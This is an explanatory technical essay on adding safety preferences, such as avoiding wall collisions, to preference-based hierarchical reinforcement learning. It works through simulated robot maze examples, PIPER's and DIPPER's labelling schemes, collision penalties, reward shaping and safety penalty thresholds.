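# Safety preferences in hierarchical reinforcement learning: extra rewards and a safe value function for choosing subgoals

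## How does a two-level agent learn from preferences?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting, receiving a number called a reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into a higher-level policy, which picks intermediate targets called subgoals, and a lower-level policy, which carries out the movements towards them. In preference-based learning, the designer collects judgements of the form "this attempt was better than that one" and fits a reward to them, instead of writing a formula for good behaviour.

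Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024), in *PIPER*, combined the two ideas to train simulated robot arms. They conceded that people may prefer paths that avoid hitting walls and that their method could miss this preference. They suggested two untested remedies: extra rewards for safe paths, and a learned "safe value function" that steers the agent towards safe subgoals. Whether either remedy could work depends on how a two-level agent learns, which one of their test tasks is simple enough to illustrate.

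### One gripper, four rooms

A robot arm slides its closed gripper across a tabletop at a fixed height. Two perpendicular walls divide the table into four rooms, which are joined by four gates. The simulator places the walls and gates at random, so the agent cannot memorise a route. The agent has 225 time steps to bring the gripper to a goal position on the table.

The *state* s is what the agent observes at a given step. Here it is three numbers for the gripper's position and 110 numbers for a map of the table, with 1 for wall and 0 for open space. An *action* a is what the agent does at that step. It has three numbers that shift the gripper and a fourth that would open or close its fingers. The *reward* r is the number the agent receives after acting. A simple choice is −1 on every step the gripper spends away from the goal and 0 once it is there. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse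 because it is the same everywhere except at the goal, so it doesn't show whether the gripper is getting closer.

A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 of its face value.

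A *value function* V(s,g) estimates this discounted total for an agent that starts in state s, pursues goal g and follows its current policy. Q(s,g,a) does the same with the first action fixed as a. With the −1 reward and γ = 0.99, a gripper ten steps from its goal has a value of about −9.6, a gripper a hundred steps away has about −63, and one that will never arrive has −100. Under this reward, the value function is in effect an estimate of travel time. It doesn't account for what the gripper brushes against on the way, because the reward doesn't either.

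### Two levels

A single policy would have to choose up to 225 small movements in a row before the sparse reward changed. Singh and colleagues trained a single-level agent on their sparse-reward tasks with a standard algorithm, and it made no significant progress. The two-level design shortens this sequence of choices. In the maze, it works as follows.

1. At step 0, a checkpoint, the higher-level policy observes the gripper's position, the map and the final goal. It outputs a subgoal g, which is simply another position on the table, perhaps one just inside the nearest gate.
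2. For the next k steps the subgoal stays fixed. The lower-level policy observes the position, the map and the subgoal, and moves the gripper. In the maze, k is 15.
3. On each of those steps the lower level receives −1 if the gripper is still further than a small distance ε from the subgoal, and 0 if it is not.
4. At step 15 comes the next checkpoint, and the higher level picks again.

The higher level therefore makes 15 decisions per attempt instead of 225. For each decision, the agent stores a record in a memory called a replay buffer: the state at the checkpoint, the final goal, the subgoal, the reward collected over the k steps, and the state after those steps. Both levels then train repeatedly on samples from their own buffers, which requires much less interaction with the environment than gathering fresh experience for every update. Learning from old experience in this way is called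 *off-policy* learning.

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, a widely copied version of the two-level agent. In HIRO, the lower level's reward is minus the remaining distance to the subgoal, so the reward rises as the agent gets closer. Some papers call the two levels "manager" and "worker", while others, such as *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), call them "planner" and "controller". In all of these, the lower level is rewarded for reaching subgoals, and only the higher level is rewarded for the task itself.

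### Two known troubles

In a two-level agent, the same subgoal has different results as the lower-level policy changes, a problem called *non-stationarity*. Suppose that early in training the higher level picks a subgoal on the far side of a gate, and the lower level runs into the wall beside the gate and stays there. The replay buffer records the subgoal as a failure. A hundred thousand steps later the lower level passes through gates easily, but the higher level is still training on the outdated record. Srivastava and Jerath (2026) point out in *S3* that the lower level has a similar problem, because it has to learn to reach subgoals while the higher level keeps changing which ones it sets.

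Nachum and colleagues updated stale records by replacing each old subgoal with the one that would make the current lower level most likely to take the recorded actions. In practice, they compared ten candidates: the original subgoal, the displacement the robot actually achieved, and eight random points around that displacement. An alternative, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), replaces the original subgoal with the place the lower level reached, as if the lower level had carried out its instructions perfectly.

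Neither HIRO's repair nor HAC's is complete. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, observe that when HIRO replaces a subgoal, the update applies to the replacement, and the subgoal the higher level actually chose gets no direct correction. HAC's substitution is sound only if the higher level's reward does not depend on the path. Liu and Jing give the example of two lower-level policies that reach the same point, one collecting a total reward of 1 on the way and the other 10, so the two are not interchangeable even though they end in the same place. A penalty for touching walls also depends on the path, so adding one to a two-level agent violates HAC's assumption.

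The problem persisted after 2018. Liu and Jing tested their remedy on Ant Fall, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot must use a block as a bridge. After ten million steps, the robot succeeded in 32.8% of attempts, compared with 9.6% for their HIRO baseline. That is a large gain, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 39 percentage points over five paired runs, but about two-thirds of attempts still failed.

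The other problem is *infeasible subgoals*. In the basic design, the higher level can pick a point inside a wall, or one in the diagonally opposite room that can't be reached in 15 steps. The lower level then receives −1 at every step of its turn and learns little. It also can't correct a bad subgoal, because its input doesn't include the final goal. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that learn from fixed datasets, where the lower level pursues a subgoal even when it is wrong.

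According to *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), hindsight relabelling, which treats the place reached as though it had been the target, often does not fix this problem. That is unsurprising, since a buffer full of relabelled successes contains little information about which subgoals were unreachable. The usual remedy is to steer the higher level towards subgoals where the lower level's value function, V^L(s,g), is high, because the value is low for subgoals the lower level is predicted not to reach.

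Some reachable subgoals are also more feasible than others. Srivastava and Jerath compare a narrow doorway with a nearby hallway junction. The lower level can reach both, but it reaches the junction far more reliably. Their method rewards the higher level for choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes. In a four-room maze, the higher level can't always follow this preference, because every route between rooms goes through a gate.

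### Learning a reward from comparisons

So far the reward has been a formula that somebody wrote down. In preference-based learning the raw material is pairs of *trajectories*, each a recorded stretch of behaviour. For every pair there is a preference label: (1, 0) if the first trajectory is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) if neither is. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a score to each step of a trajectory, and the scores add up to a total, R₁ for the first and R₂ for the second. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the two totals into a probability that the first trajectory wins:

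P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose one recorded crossing of the maze ends at the goal with a total score of 3, and another ends in a corner with a total of 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(1) is about 2.7, and P is 20.1/22.8, or about 0.88. P depends only on the difference between the totals, so 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, and equal totals always give 0.5. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins.

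Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the *cross-entropy loss*,

loss = −[y₁ log P + y₂ log(1 − P)]

where y₁ and y₂ are the two entries of the label. If the label agrees that the first crossing was better, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and the scores barely move. If the label favours the second, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is more than seven times as strong. A tie gives 1.13, and the loss for a tied pair reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the totals are equal. Tie labels are therefore not neutral. They train the network to score two trajectories alike, whatever differences a viewer might have noticed between them.

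A label applies to a whole trajectory and does not identify the step that made it better. The network has to infer this from many overlapping comparisons. For example, if trajectories that pass through a gate are consistently preferred to those that do not, the states around gates end up with higher scores.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this approach into deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They fitted a neural reward model to people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long, while training a policy on the model's scores. Their agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without access to the true reward, from human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

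The main reason to learn from human comparisons, despite the time they take, is that many behaviours are easy to recognise and hard to specify. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, and it is not obvious what formula over joint angles would have produced the same behaviour. A formula that is only roughly right is also risky, because the agent will maximise what the designer wrote, even if the designer meant something else. The researchers also found that people could compare two clips consistently much more easily than they could give consistent absolute scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict scores.

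People's choices can also reflect things that a computed label would miss or weigh badly. On a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly outperformed labels computed from the task's true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. This result comes from a single training run, but it is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach an agent to avoid walls.

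A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour similar to that in the comparisons it was trained on, so labelling has to continue as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, one agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

### Putting the two together

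For a two-level agent, the designer compares the higher level's trajectories. Each trajectory lists the checkpoint states and the subgoal picked at each one, so a full crossing of the maze is a list of 15 state-subgoal pairs. The reward model scores each pair, and these scores replace the stored rewards in the higher level's replay buffer. The higher level then trains on the new rewards. The lower level still earns its reward for reaching subgoals.

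Training a two-level agent from preferences takes many labels. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which trains the higher level directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, used about 10,000 comparisons per task. At the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors took over each short clip, people would need eight to fourteen hours to label each task. This method and the related two-level method discussed earlier both compute their labels from the task's success signal instead.

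In *PIPER*, Singh and colleagues argue that a learned reward eliminates non-stationarity because its scores do not depend on the changing lower level. That seems too strong. Replacing the reward in an old record does not change the record's final state, which is still where an outdated lower level ended up. The preference labels also depend on the lower level's past behavior, since they depend on where each trajectory led. If the lower level repeatedly failed to get through the gate early in training, the reward model will have learned from those comparisons to give low scores to subgoals beyond the gate, and the low scores will persist until enough newer comparisons outweigh the early ones.

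## What do PIPER's automatic preferences leave out?

PIPER learns from automatically generated preferences. Singh and colleagues thought it impractical to collect human judgements for every task, so they wrote a rule that compares two trajectories and outputs the preference label. They call this *primitive-in-the-loop* feedback, after "primitive", their word for the lower-level policy. The rule depends on whether the gripper is at the final goal at certain moments. It doesn't account for wall collisions, and neither does anything later in training.

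### How the rule labels a pair

Each time the lower level finishes its k steps, the rule assigns a reward:

r^s = −1 if the gripper is further than ε from the final goal, and 0 otherwise

PIPER adds up these rewards over each trajectory and labels the one with the higher total as preferred (Equation 5 in the paper). An attempt in the maze has 15 turns, with one check each, so every total is a whole number between −15 and 0. If the gripper stays at the goal once it arrives, the total depends only on how many turns it took to get there.

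Five imaginary crossings of the same maze show what the rule can distinguish.

| Crossing | What happens on the way | Arrives at step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes through the middle of every gate | 140 | −9 |
| B | Scrapes along a wall for 30 steps without slowing down | 140 | −9 |
| C | Snags on a gatepost for 12 steps | 152 | −10 |
| D | Takes a wide detour and touches nothing | 152 | −10 |
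| E | Cuts a corner and scrapes the gatepost | 134 | −8 |

A and B tie, and a tie label trains the reward model to score them alike. C and D also tie, although C hit a gatepost and D touched nothing. E beats all the others because it took the quickest route, despite the scrape.

If the rule checked all 225 steps, it would separate arrival times more finely, but A and B would still tie because each check measures only the distance to the goal.

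The higher level's replay buffer has a similar gap, because it stores the states at the start and end of each turn but not the states in between. If the gripper hits a wall on the seventh step and is clear of it by the fifteenth, the record may look just like one from a turn without a collision. A designer who later wanted to penalise collisions couldn't identify them from this buffer and would have to log each contact as it happened.

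The reward model receives the gripper's position and the map, so it could in principle learn to give low scores near walls. But the labels train it to do so only where being near a wall tends to make the task take longer.

### Substitute goals

Early in training almost no attempt reaches the goal, so almost every pair ties at −15. Singh and colleagues found that they could not reliably learn a reward from such labels. They therefore used hindsight relabelling, which substitutes places the agent did reach for the original goals. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out, these goals are easy at first, because an untrained agent doesn't get far, and become harder as the agent improves.

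PIPER applies this to pairs of attempts by picking a substitute goal at random from the gripper's positions at the checkpoints of either attempt, then recomputing both totals for that goal. Suppose both attempts failed and tied at −15, and the program picks the gripper's position at step 90 of the first attempt. The first attempt now has at least one success and a total of −14 or better, while the second never reached that position and still has −15, which breaks the tie in favor of the first.

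This can make a collision count as a success. Suppose the first attempt ran into a wall at step 90 and stayed there until the end. That spot now makes up nine of the 28 candidate goals. When the program picks it, the stuck attempt is at its "goal" for ten of the 15 checks and wins with a score of −5 against −15. The label is correct, since the attempt did reach that spot, but changing the goal has removed the only sign that something went wrong, which was the failure to reach the original goal.

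### Reachability as a tie-breaker

PIPER also has a safeguard against infeasible subgoals. At each checkpoint the program adds the lower level's value for the chosen subgoal, multiplied by a small weight α:

label total = Σ [r^s + α·V^L(s,g)]

Singh and colleagues derive this sum from a regularised training objective, but in the algorithm the extra term affects training only by changing which trajectory is labelled as preferred. Its influence depends on α, which they set separately for each task. With a discount factor of 0.99, V^L lies between −100 and 0, which limits how much the term can contribute over a whole attempt.

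| Task | Steps | k | Checks | α | Largest contribution of V^L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 225 | 15 | 15 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
| Pick and place | 50 | 7 | about 7 | 10⁻⁴ | about 0.07 |
| Push | 50 | 7 | about 7 | 10⁻⁴ | about 0.07 |
| Hollow block | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Kitchen | 225 | 15 | 15 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0015 |

One check at the goal adds 1 to an attempt's score, so at these weights V^L can only break ties. But the label is (1, 0) whether the winning attempt scores higher by 0.0001 or by ten, so when two attempts tie on success, V^L determines the entire label.

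Walls affect V^L only through travel time. If a subgoal is ten steps away and the lower level usually loses five steps by snagging on a gatepost, the value drops from about −9.6 to about −14.0. A five-step detour that touches nothing lowers it by the same amount. If the gripper scrapes the post without slowing down, the value stays at about −9.6.

V^L is also a prediction averaged over what the lower level usually does from that state, so a collision in one of the attempts being compared barely changes it.

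The tie-breaker can even favour contact. Suppose two attempts need the same number of turns. One has subgoals in the middle of the gates, twelve steps apart, and the other has subgoals right beside the gateposts, ten steps apart. The values are about −11.4 per subgoal for the first and −9.6 for the second, so the second attempt gets the preference label.

Singh and colleagues report that a very small α loses the benefit of the regulariser and that a very large one leads to "degenerate solutions". One such solution could be staying still. If the higher level always picks the gripper's current position as the subgoal, V^L is 0 at every checkpoint and the total is −15. An attempt that crosses the maze in ten turns, with subgoals ten steps apart, has a total of −9 − 96α, so staying still scores higher than reaching the goal once α exceeds about 0.06.

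### From labels to behaviour

The program labels each sampled pair under several substitute goals. The reward model trains on those labels, and its scores then replace the higher level's stored rewards. Because the reward model keeps changing during training, the scores come from a copy that is updated more gradually. Singh and colleagues found that training was much less stable without the copy.

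Subtracting a penalty from the environment's reward whenever the gripper touches a wall wouldn't work in PIPER. The higher level would never train on the penalty, because PIPER replaces the stored rewards with new scores. The lower level wouldn't either, because its reward depends only on the distance to the subgoal. A preference for paths that avoid walls has to come in through the labels or a new term.

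### What the experiments measured

Singh and colleagues tested PIPER on five simulated tasks: the maze, carrying a block to a goal, pushing one to a goal, placing a hollow block over a fixed post, and opening a microwave door in a kitchen. They ran every method with five random seeds and compared success rates. In every task except the maze, the agents also learned from one human demonstration. PIPER succeeded in more than 50% of attempts on difficult tasks where most other methods made no significant progress.

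PIPER's results were less impressive in the maze, where RAPS and SAC-Dense outperformed it. RAPS used a hand-designed lower level that moves in a straight line towards each subgoal, and SAC-Dense was a single-level agent with a detailed hand-written reward. The V^L term helped considerably with carrying and pushing blocks, but only slightly in the maze, the hollow-block task and the kitchen. Hindsight relabelling also made only a minor difference in the maze.

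SAC-Dense's result weakens the case for using learned preferences to avoid walls, at least in the maze. A hand-written reward can include a penalty for touching a wall, and in this task the hand-written reward also led to more successes. Learned preferences have a clearer advantage in the kitchen, where SAC-Dense failed completely.

Singh and colleagues also tried human preferences with PEBBLE, a method that trains a single-level agent from comparisons. It performed poorly on all five tasks, but this is little evidence about human labels because PEBBLE also lacked the two-level structure. A single-level agent with PIPER's automatic labels also did much worse than PIPER, so the missing level may explain most of the failure. The experiments don't include a two-level agent with human labels, which is the test needed to judge those labels.

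None of PIPER's experiments counted collisions, so a gripper that scraped through every gate was scored as a success, the same as one that touched nothing. The omission is a little surprising, since the simulator has the position of every wall and counting contacts would have taken little work. Without that count, nobody can tell whether PIPER's maze agent already avoids walls or hits them constantly.

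Other work shows that the definition of success can affect results a good deal. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark in which simulated robots tidy a home, includes a test that fails any attempt whose accumulated collision force exceeds 1,400 newtons, a limit based on industry safety standards. This limit lowered performance by 5 to 20%, depending on the task. Under strict limits, policies trained to handle a single object did notably better than policies trained on all objects, so a collision limit may also affect which method looks best. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024), which trains an agent to choose safer subgoals, counts an attempt as solved only if the agent gets within 0.3 metres of the goal without any collision. By that standard, crossings B, C and E would all fail.

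*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tests whether an agent's existing scores can warn of a collision, using navigation agents that follow written instructions. It measures the probability that a risky move gets a higher warning score than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Signals taken from the agents' own outputs scored from about 0.30 to 0.67. A signal that scores well below 0.5 can still be informative if the designer reverses it, but the direction varied from agent to agent. Predicting a first contact required information about the surrounding geometry.

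These agents are very different from PIPER's gripper. Still, V^L is also a score that the agent computes for another purpose, so it is unlikely to warn reliably of collisions. The same benchmark suggests that adding a small safety bonus to choose between moves with similar scores might not be enough either. Only 0.4 to 4.0% of risky decisions had a geometrically safe alternative within 10 score points of the chosen move, so in most cases a small bonus would not have changed the decision.

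### The limitation and the two suggestions

Singh and colleagues write in their discussion section that human preferences may contain information that the automatic labels miss. For example, "humans may prefer trajectories that are safe to traverse", without hitting walls. They suggest adding rewards to Equation 5 that favour safe trajectories.

Equation 5 simply compares success totals. The final algorithm uses a later version that adds substitute goals and the V^L term, so the extra reward would have to be included in that version as well.

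Singh and colleagues note that the V^L term "in its naive form" may not lead to safe subgoals, so they propose learning a new safe value function, V^s(s,g), that would regularise the higher level towards safe ones. The proposal is only a few sentences long. They don't define a safe trajectory beyond the example of wall collisions, and they don't explain what data would train V^s or how to weigh it against V^L. They state that they did not explore these ideas in the paper and would like to address the limitations in future work.

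### DIPPER

The group's next method dropped the reward model. Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *DIPPER*, trained the higher level with *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts the policy itself until the subgoals in preferred trajectories become more likely. If trajectory 1 is the preferred one, the loss is

loss = −log σ( Σ [β log π(g₁|s₁) + λV^L(s₁,g₁)] − Σ [β log π(g₂|s₂) + λV^L(s₂,g₂)] )

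Here π(g|s) is the probability that the higher level picks subgoal g in state s, β and λ are weights, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. Each trajectory's score now comes from the policy's own probabilities. The correction is largest when those scores rank the two trajectories in the wrong order.

The sign of the V^L term is puzzling. If the preferred trajectory already has the higher V^L, the term reduces the loss and the correction, so reachable subgoals get less encouragement than they would without it. The sign works as intended in the full derivation, where the term is the gap between the current lower level's value and the best achievable value, but the practical formula keeps only an estimate of the best achievable value. The regulariser still helped in the experiments, so perhaps the code differs from the formula. Anyone who wants to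 put a safety value in the same place should check the sign first.

The first draft describes a human annotator who supplies the comparisons, and the expanded version, *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also presents the method as a way to learn from human feedback on sequences of subgoals. The 10,000 comparisons for the maze draw on 1.35 million steps of experience, or about 6,000 full attempts. This data can help with collisions only if the labels account for contact. A label based on success alone would not reflect a scrape that causes no delay.

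DIPPER improved on earlier methods by up to 40% in the harder tasks. In the maze, it again did worse than simpler or more specialised methods, including RAPS and the hindsight-based HAC. It outperformed PIPER on all four tasks tested, but that version of PIPER had no hindsight relabelling, so the comparison doesn't show which complete method is better.

The expanded paper also measures the average distance between the subgoals the higher level picks and the places the lower level reaches, as well as the lower level's own value estimate for those subgoals. DIPPER did well on both, but they measure reachability rather than safety. A gripper that slides along a wall and stops exactly on its subgoal gets a perfect distance score. The paper is also more specific about what happens when the weight on V^L is too large. The higher level may keep picking trivial subgoals and never reach the final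 goal.

Singh and colleagues presented DIPPER at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and it appears to be their most recent work on two-level agents that learn from preferences. The limitations they discuss are how well the method handles unfamiliar states and high-dimensional subgoals, such as images. DIPPER has no safety term and does not return to the idea of a safe value function.

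## Can an extra reward term make safe paths preferred?

DIPPER left the safety problem where PIPER had put it, so the suggestion to reward safe trajectories still has to be worked out. Suppose the simulator has a collision detector that outputs 1 on every step when the gripper touches a wall or comes too near one, and 0 otherwise. This signal is the *collision cost*. The simplest way to use it is to change the score that decides each preference label:

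score = success score − w × collision steps

The success score is PIPER's old total, which lies between −15 and 0 in the maze, and w is the safety weight. The program still marks the attempt with the higher score as preferred.

### Choosing the weight

Three new crossings show what the weight does.

| Crossing | At the goal by | Collision steps | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.1 | Score at w = 0.2 |
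|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | check 10 | 0 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Scraping | check 10 | 12 | −9 | −10.2 | −11.4 |
| Shortcut | check 8 | 12 | −7 | −8.2 | −9.4 |

Without the extra term, Clean and Scraping score the same. Any positive weight w makes Clean score higher than Scraping. Shortcut saves two turns, so a small weight isn't enough to put Clean ahead of it. At w = 0.1, Shortcut's 12 collision steps lower its score by only 1.2, and it still scores higher than Clean. Clean scores higher only when 12w > 2, or w > 2/12 (about 0.167).

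The weight sets how much delay the agent should accept to avoid contact. At 0.167, six collision steps carry the same penalty as one turn of 15 steps, so each collision step counts as much as 2.5 steps of delay. The task doesn't determine whether this weight is right, so the designer has to choose it or learn it from people.

The weight can also be too high. An attempt that stays still and touches nothing scores −15, which is higher than Scraping's score once w exceeds 0.5, even though Scraping reached the goal. A crossing that arrives by check 10 with 30 collision steps scores lower than staying still at any weight above 0.2. Early in training, the gripper hits walls often and rarely arrives, so a high weight could teach the higher level to keep it still. A designer who wants Clean to beat Shortcut, and the crossing with 30 collision steps to beat staying still, must choose a weight between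 0.167 and 0.2.

The collision term fixes one fault in PIPER's substitute goals. Without it, if the program chose the spot where an attempt got stuck against a wall at step 90 as the goal, that attempt could score −5, higher than a collision-free attempt at −15. The term penalizes the stuck attempt for about 135 steps of contact, so the collision-free attempt ranks higher once w exceeds about 0.074. At w = 0.1, a single collision step also outweighs the most that the feasibility value V^L can contribute to a whole attempt.

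### What the labels lose

At w = 0.2, Clean beats Shortcut by 0.4. If Shortcut had touched the wall for 100 steps instead of 12, Clean would have won by 18. The label is (1, 0) in both cases because it shows only which attempt was better, not how much harm the worse one did.

Human labels can preserve some of this information because people are inconsistent when two options are close. If they choose one crossing 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 2 between the scores, and a larger majority gives a larger gap. PIPER's rule labels the same pair the same way every time, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, whether the harm was small or large. The size of the gap then depends on the network and the length of training.

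More data doesn't necessarily help, because several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data is unlimited (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022). But a varied set of comparisons does narrow down the exchange rate, w, if it includes pairs close to the point where the preference flips. For example, if Clean beats a crossing that is two turns faster with 12 collision steps, and loses to one that is three turns faster with 12, then w must lie between 0.167 and 0.25.

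The reward model also has to predict the labels from only the state and the subgoal at each checkpoint. If Clean and Scraping have the same positions and subgoals at every checkpoint and differ only in between, it gets identical inputs for both and must give them equal totals. The loss for that pair then can't fall below 0.69, however accurate the collision detector is.

It can still learn which subgoals tend to lead to contact. If subgoals beside a gatepost lead to contact more often than subgoals in the middle of the gate, their scores will fall over many comparisons. This is useful because the higher level controls only the choice of subgoal. But learning it takes many labels, because the contact may have happened in only one of the 15 turns in an attempt.

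A designer could skip the labels and subtract w × collision steps from the reward model's score for each turn. This preserves information about how large the harm was and in which turn it happened. But a learned score has no fixed unit, so if further training doubles the gaps between scores, the same w counts for half as much. Neither the labels nor this penalty changes the lower level's reward, so its training never discourages it from brushing a post on the way.

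### Labels that go out of date

The number of collisions depends on the lower-level policy at the time. Suppose the lower level scrapes the post on eight of every ten trips through a gate early in training, but on only one in ten later. PIPER's published algorithm never removes labels and weights them all equally. When the set has equal numbers of old and new trips, the average scrape rate in the data is 45%. With nine times as many new trips as old ones, it is still 17%, although the true rate is now 10%.

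The opposite error is also possible and is more dangerous. Because its reward favours speed, the lower level may learn to turn more tightly at corners it used to take wide. Old labels would then make the gate look safer than it now is.

The claim that PIPER's learned reward eliminates non-stationarity was too strong, because PIPER's labels depended on past lower-level behaviour even without a collision term. At any one moment, the reward model gives the same score to the same state and subgoal, however old the record is. But V^L, which breaks ties in the labels, is the lower level's current estimate, so it also changes during training. Singh and colleagues attribute training instability to "non-stationary reward models", and in their abstract they claim, more accurately, only that the method can "mitigate" non-stationarity.

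A collision term makes the dependence on the lower level worse. The program can use the recorded positions to recompute success for a new goal, but not how often the current lower level would have touched the wall. The designer has to gather new attempts and drop the old labels or give them less weight. This takes only simulation time if the labels are automatic, but with human labels the designer would have to pay people to repeat hours of work each time the lower level changed appreciably.

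### Safety bonuses that cancel out

A small bonus for moving away from the nearest wall, with an equal penalty for moving towards it, can't make the agent prefer safe paths, even though it seems to reward safety. A designer might choose this term because it gives a smoother signal than contact with a wall, which is abrupt.

The reason is a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, add the reward

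F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding rewards of this form is called *potential-based shaping*. It does not change which policies are optimal.

Suppose the potential is −1 near a wall and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.99. The gripper moves next to a wall, stays there for one more step and then leaves. The extra rewards are −0.99, 0.01 and 1. After discounting, they are −0.99, 0.0099 and 0.9801, which add up to 0. The sum is also 0 if the gripper scrapes along the wall for fifty steps, because the rewards for staying and leaving cancel the penalty for entering. In general, each later state's potential enters the sum twice with opposite signs, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that.

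The theorem was a response to shaping rewards that had produced unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction but subtracts nothing for moves in the wrong direction, riding in a circle becomes better than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potential-based shaping prevents it by subtracting 3 points for each move back.

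A safety preference cannot have that protection. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, potential-based rewards are the only ones guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A reward that makes the agent prefer a longer, safer route must therefore take another form, and it may change the best policy in ways the designer did not intend. Subtracting w for each collision step is not potential-based, because the agent never gets the points back. The penalty can therefore make Clean better than Shortcut, but it can also make staying still better than both.

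Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one that starts from different value estimates. A low potential near walls would make the agent avoid them at first, but if contact carries no penalty, the agent will gradually correct its estimates through experience. Combined with a real collision penalty, the same potential could help the agent find safe routes sooner.

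The cancellation is even simpler in PIPER's labels because the program adds up scores without discounting. The shaping terms reduce to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so two crossings with the same start and finish get the same addition, and Clean and Scraping still tie.

### How large must a penalty be?

A weight of 0.1 was too small to make Clean rank above Shortcut. Two theorems give a weight that is always large enough, provided that safety means never touching a wall.

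Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, treat a violation as permanent. Once the agent enters an unsafe state it stays there and receives −C on every later step. They also allow for states where a violation has not happened yet but is no longer avoidable, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. If a violation always follows within H steps of entering such a state, then every optimal action is safe when

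C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards the task can give on one step. The proof compares two extremes. At best, a dangerous action earns r_max for H steps and −C for ever after. At worst, a safe action earns r_min for ever. The condition makes the best dangerous outcome worse than the worst safe one.

In the maze, r_max is 0 and r_min is −1, so C has to exceed 1/γ^H. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this threshold is about 1.11 per step, or 111 in total after discounting, compared with a total penalty of 100 for never reaching the goal. Hitting a wall has to be worse than never finishing, or an agent might do better by crashing on purpose. With C = 0.5, for example, an agent loses 50 by crashing, while a gripper a hundred steps from its goal loses about 63 by travelling there safely.

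Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for a single penalty p at the moment of failure. There is always a finite threshold above which every optimal policy is safe and also earns as much task reward as any safe policy can. For the maze, with failure following within ten steps, their formula gives about 112, close to the figure from Thomas and colleagues. Raising the penalty further leaves the best policy unchanged, since that policy never pays it. (By a "safe value function" they mean a value function for the whole task whose optimal policies are all safe. PIPER's proposed V^s would be a separate estimate of how safely the agent can pursue a subgoal.)

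The threshold for C grows exponentially with the delay before failure, and it grows faster when the agent looks less far ahead. If a violation can occur 100 steps after it becomes unavoidable, the condition from Thomas and colleagues requires C to be above 2.7 with γ = 0.99, but above 37,000 with γ = 0.9. A slow gripper can stop almost at once, so the delay matters much less for the maze than for a car.

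The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was for being near the right position regardless of speed, the penalty had to be 111. When the agent instead lost reward for high speed and for firing the thruster, the penalty had to be 136. With PIPER's reward of −1 per step, the agent loses reward even on a safe path, so crashing can reduce its total loss. A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere would remove that advantage and work with a much smaller penalty.

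#### Where the guarantee stops

Both theorems assume that an action always has the same result. This is false for the higher level, even in a deterministic simulator, because the lower level may scrape the post on one trip and miss it on the next, and its behaviour changes during training. Early on, there may be no subgoal that reliably avoids contact. Massiani and colleagues expect penalising failure to do harm in such cases and recommend a limit on risk instead.

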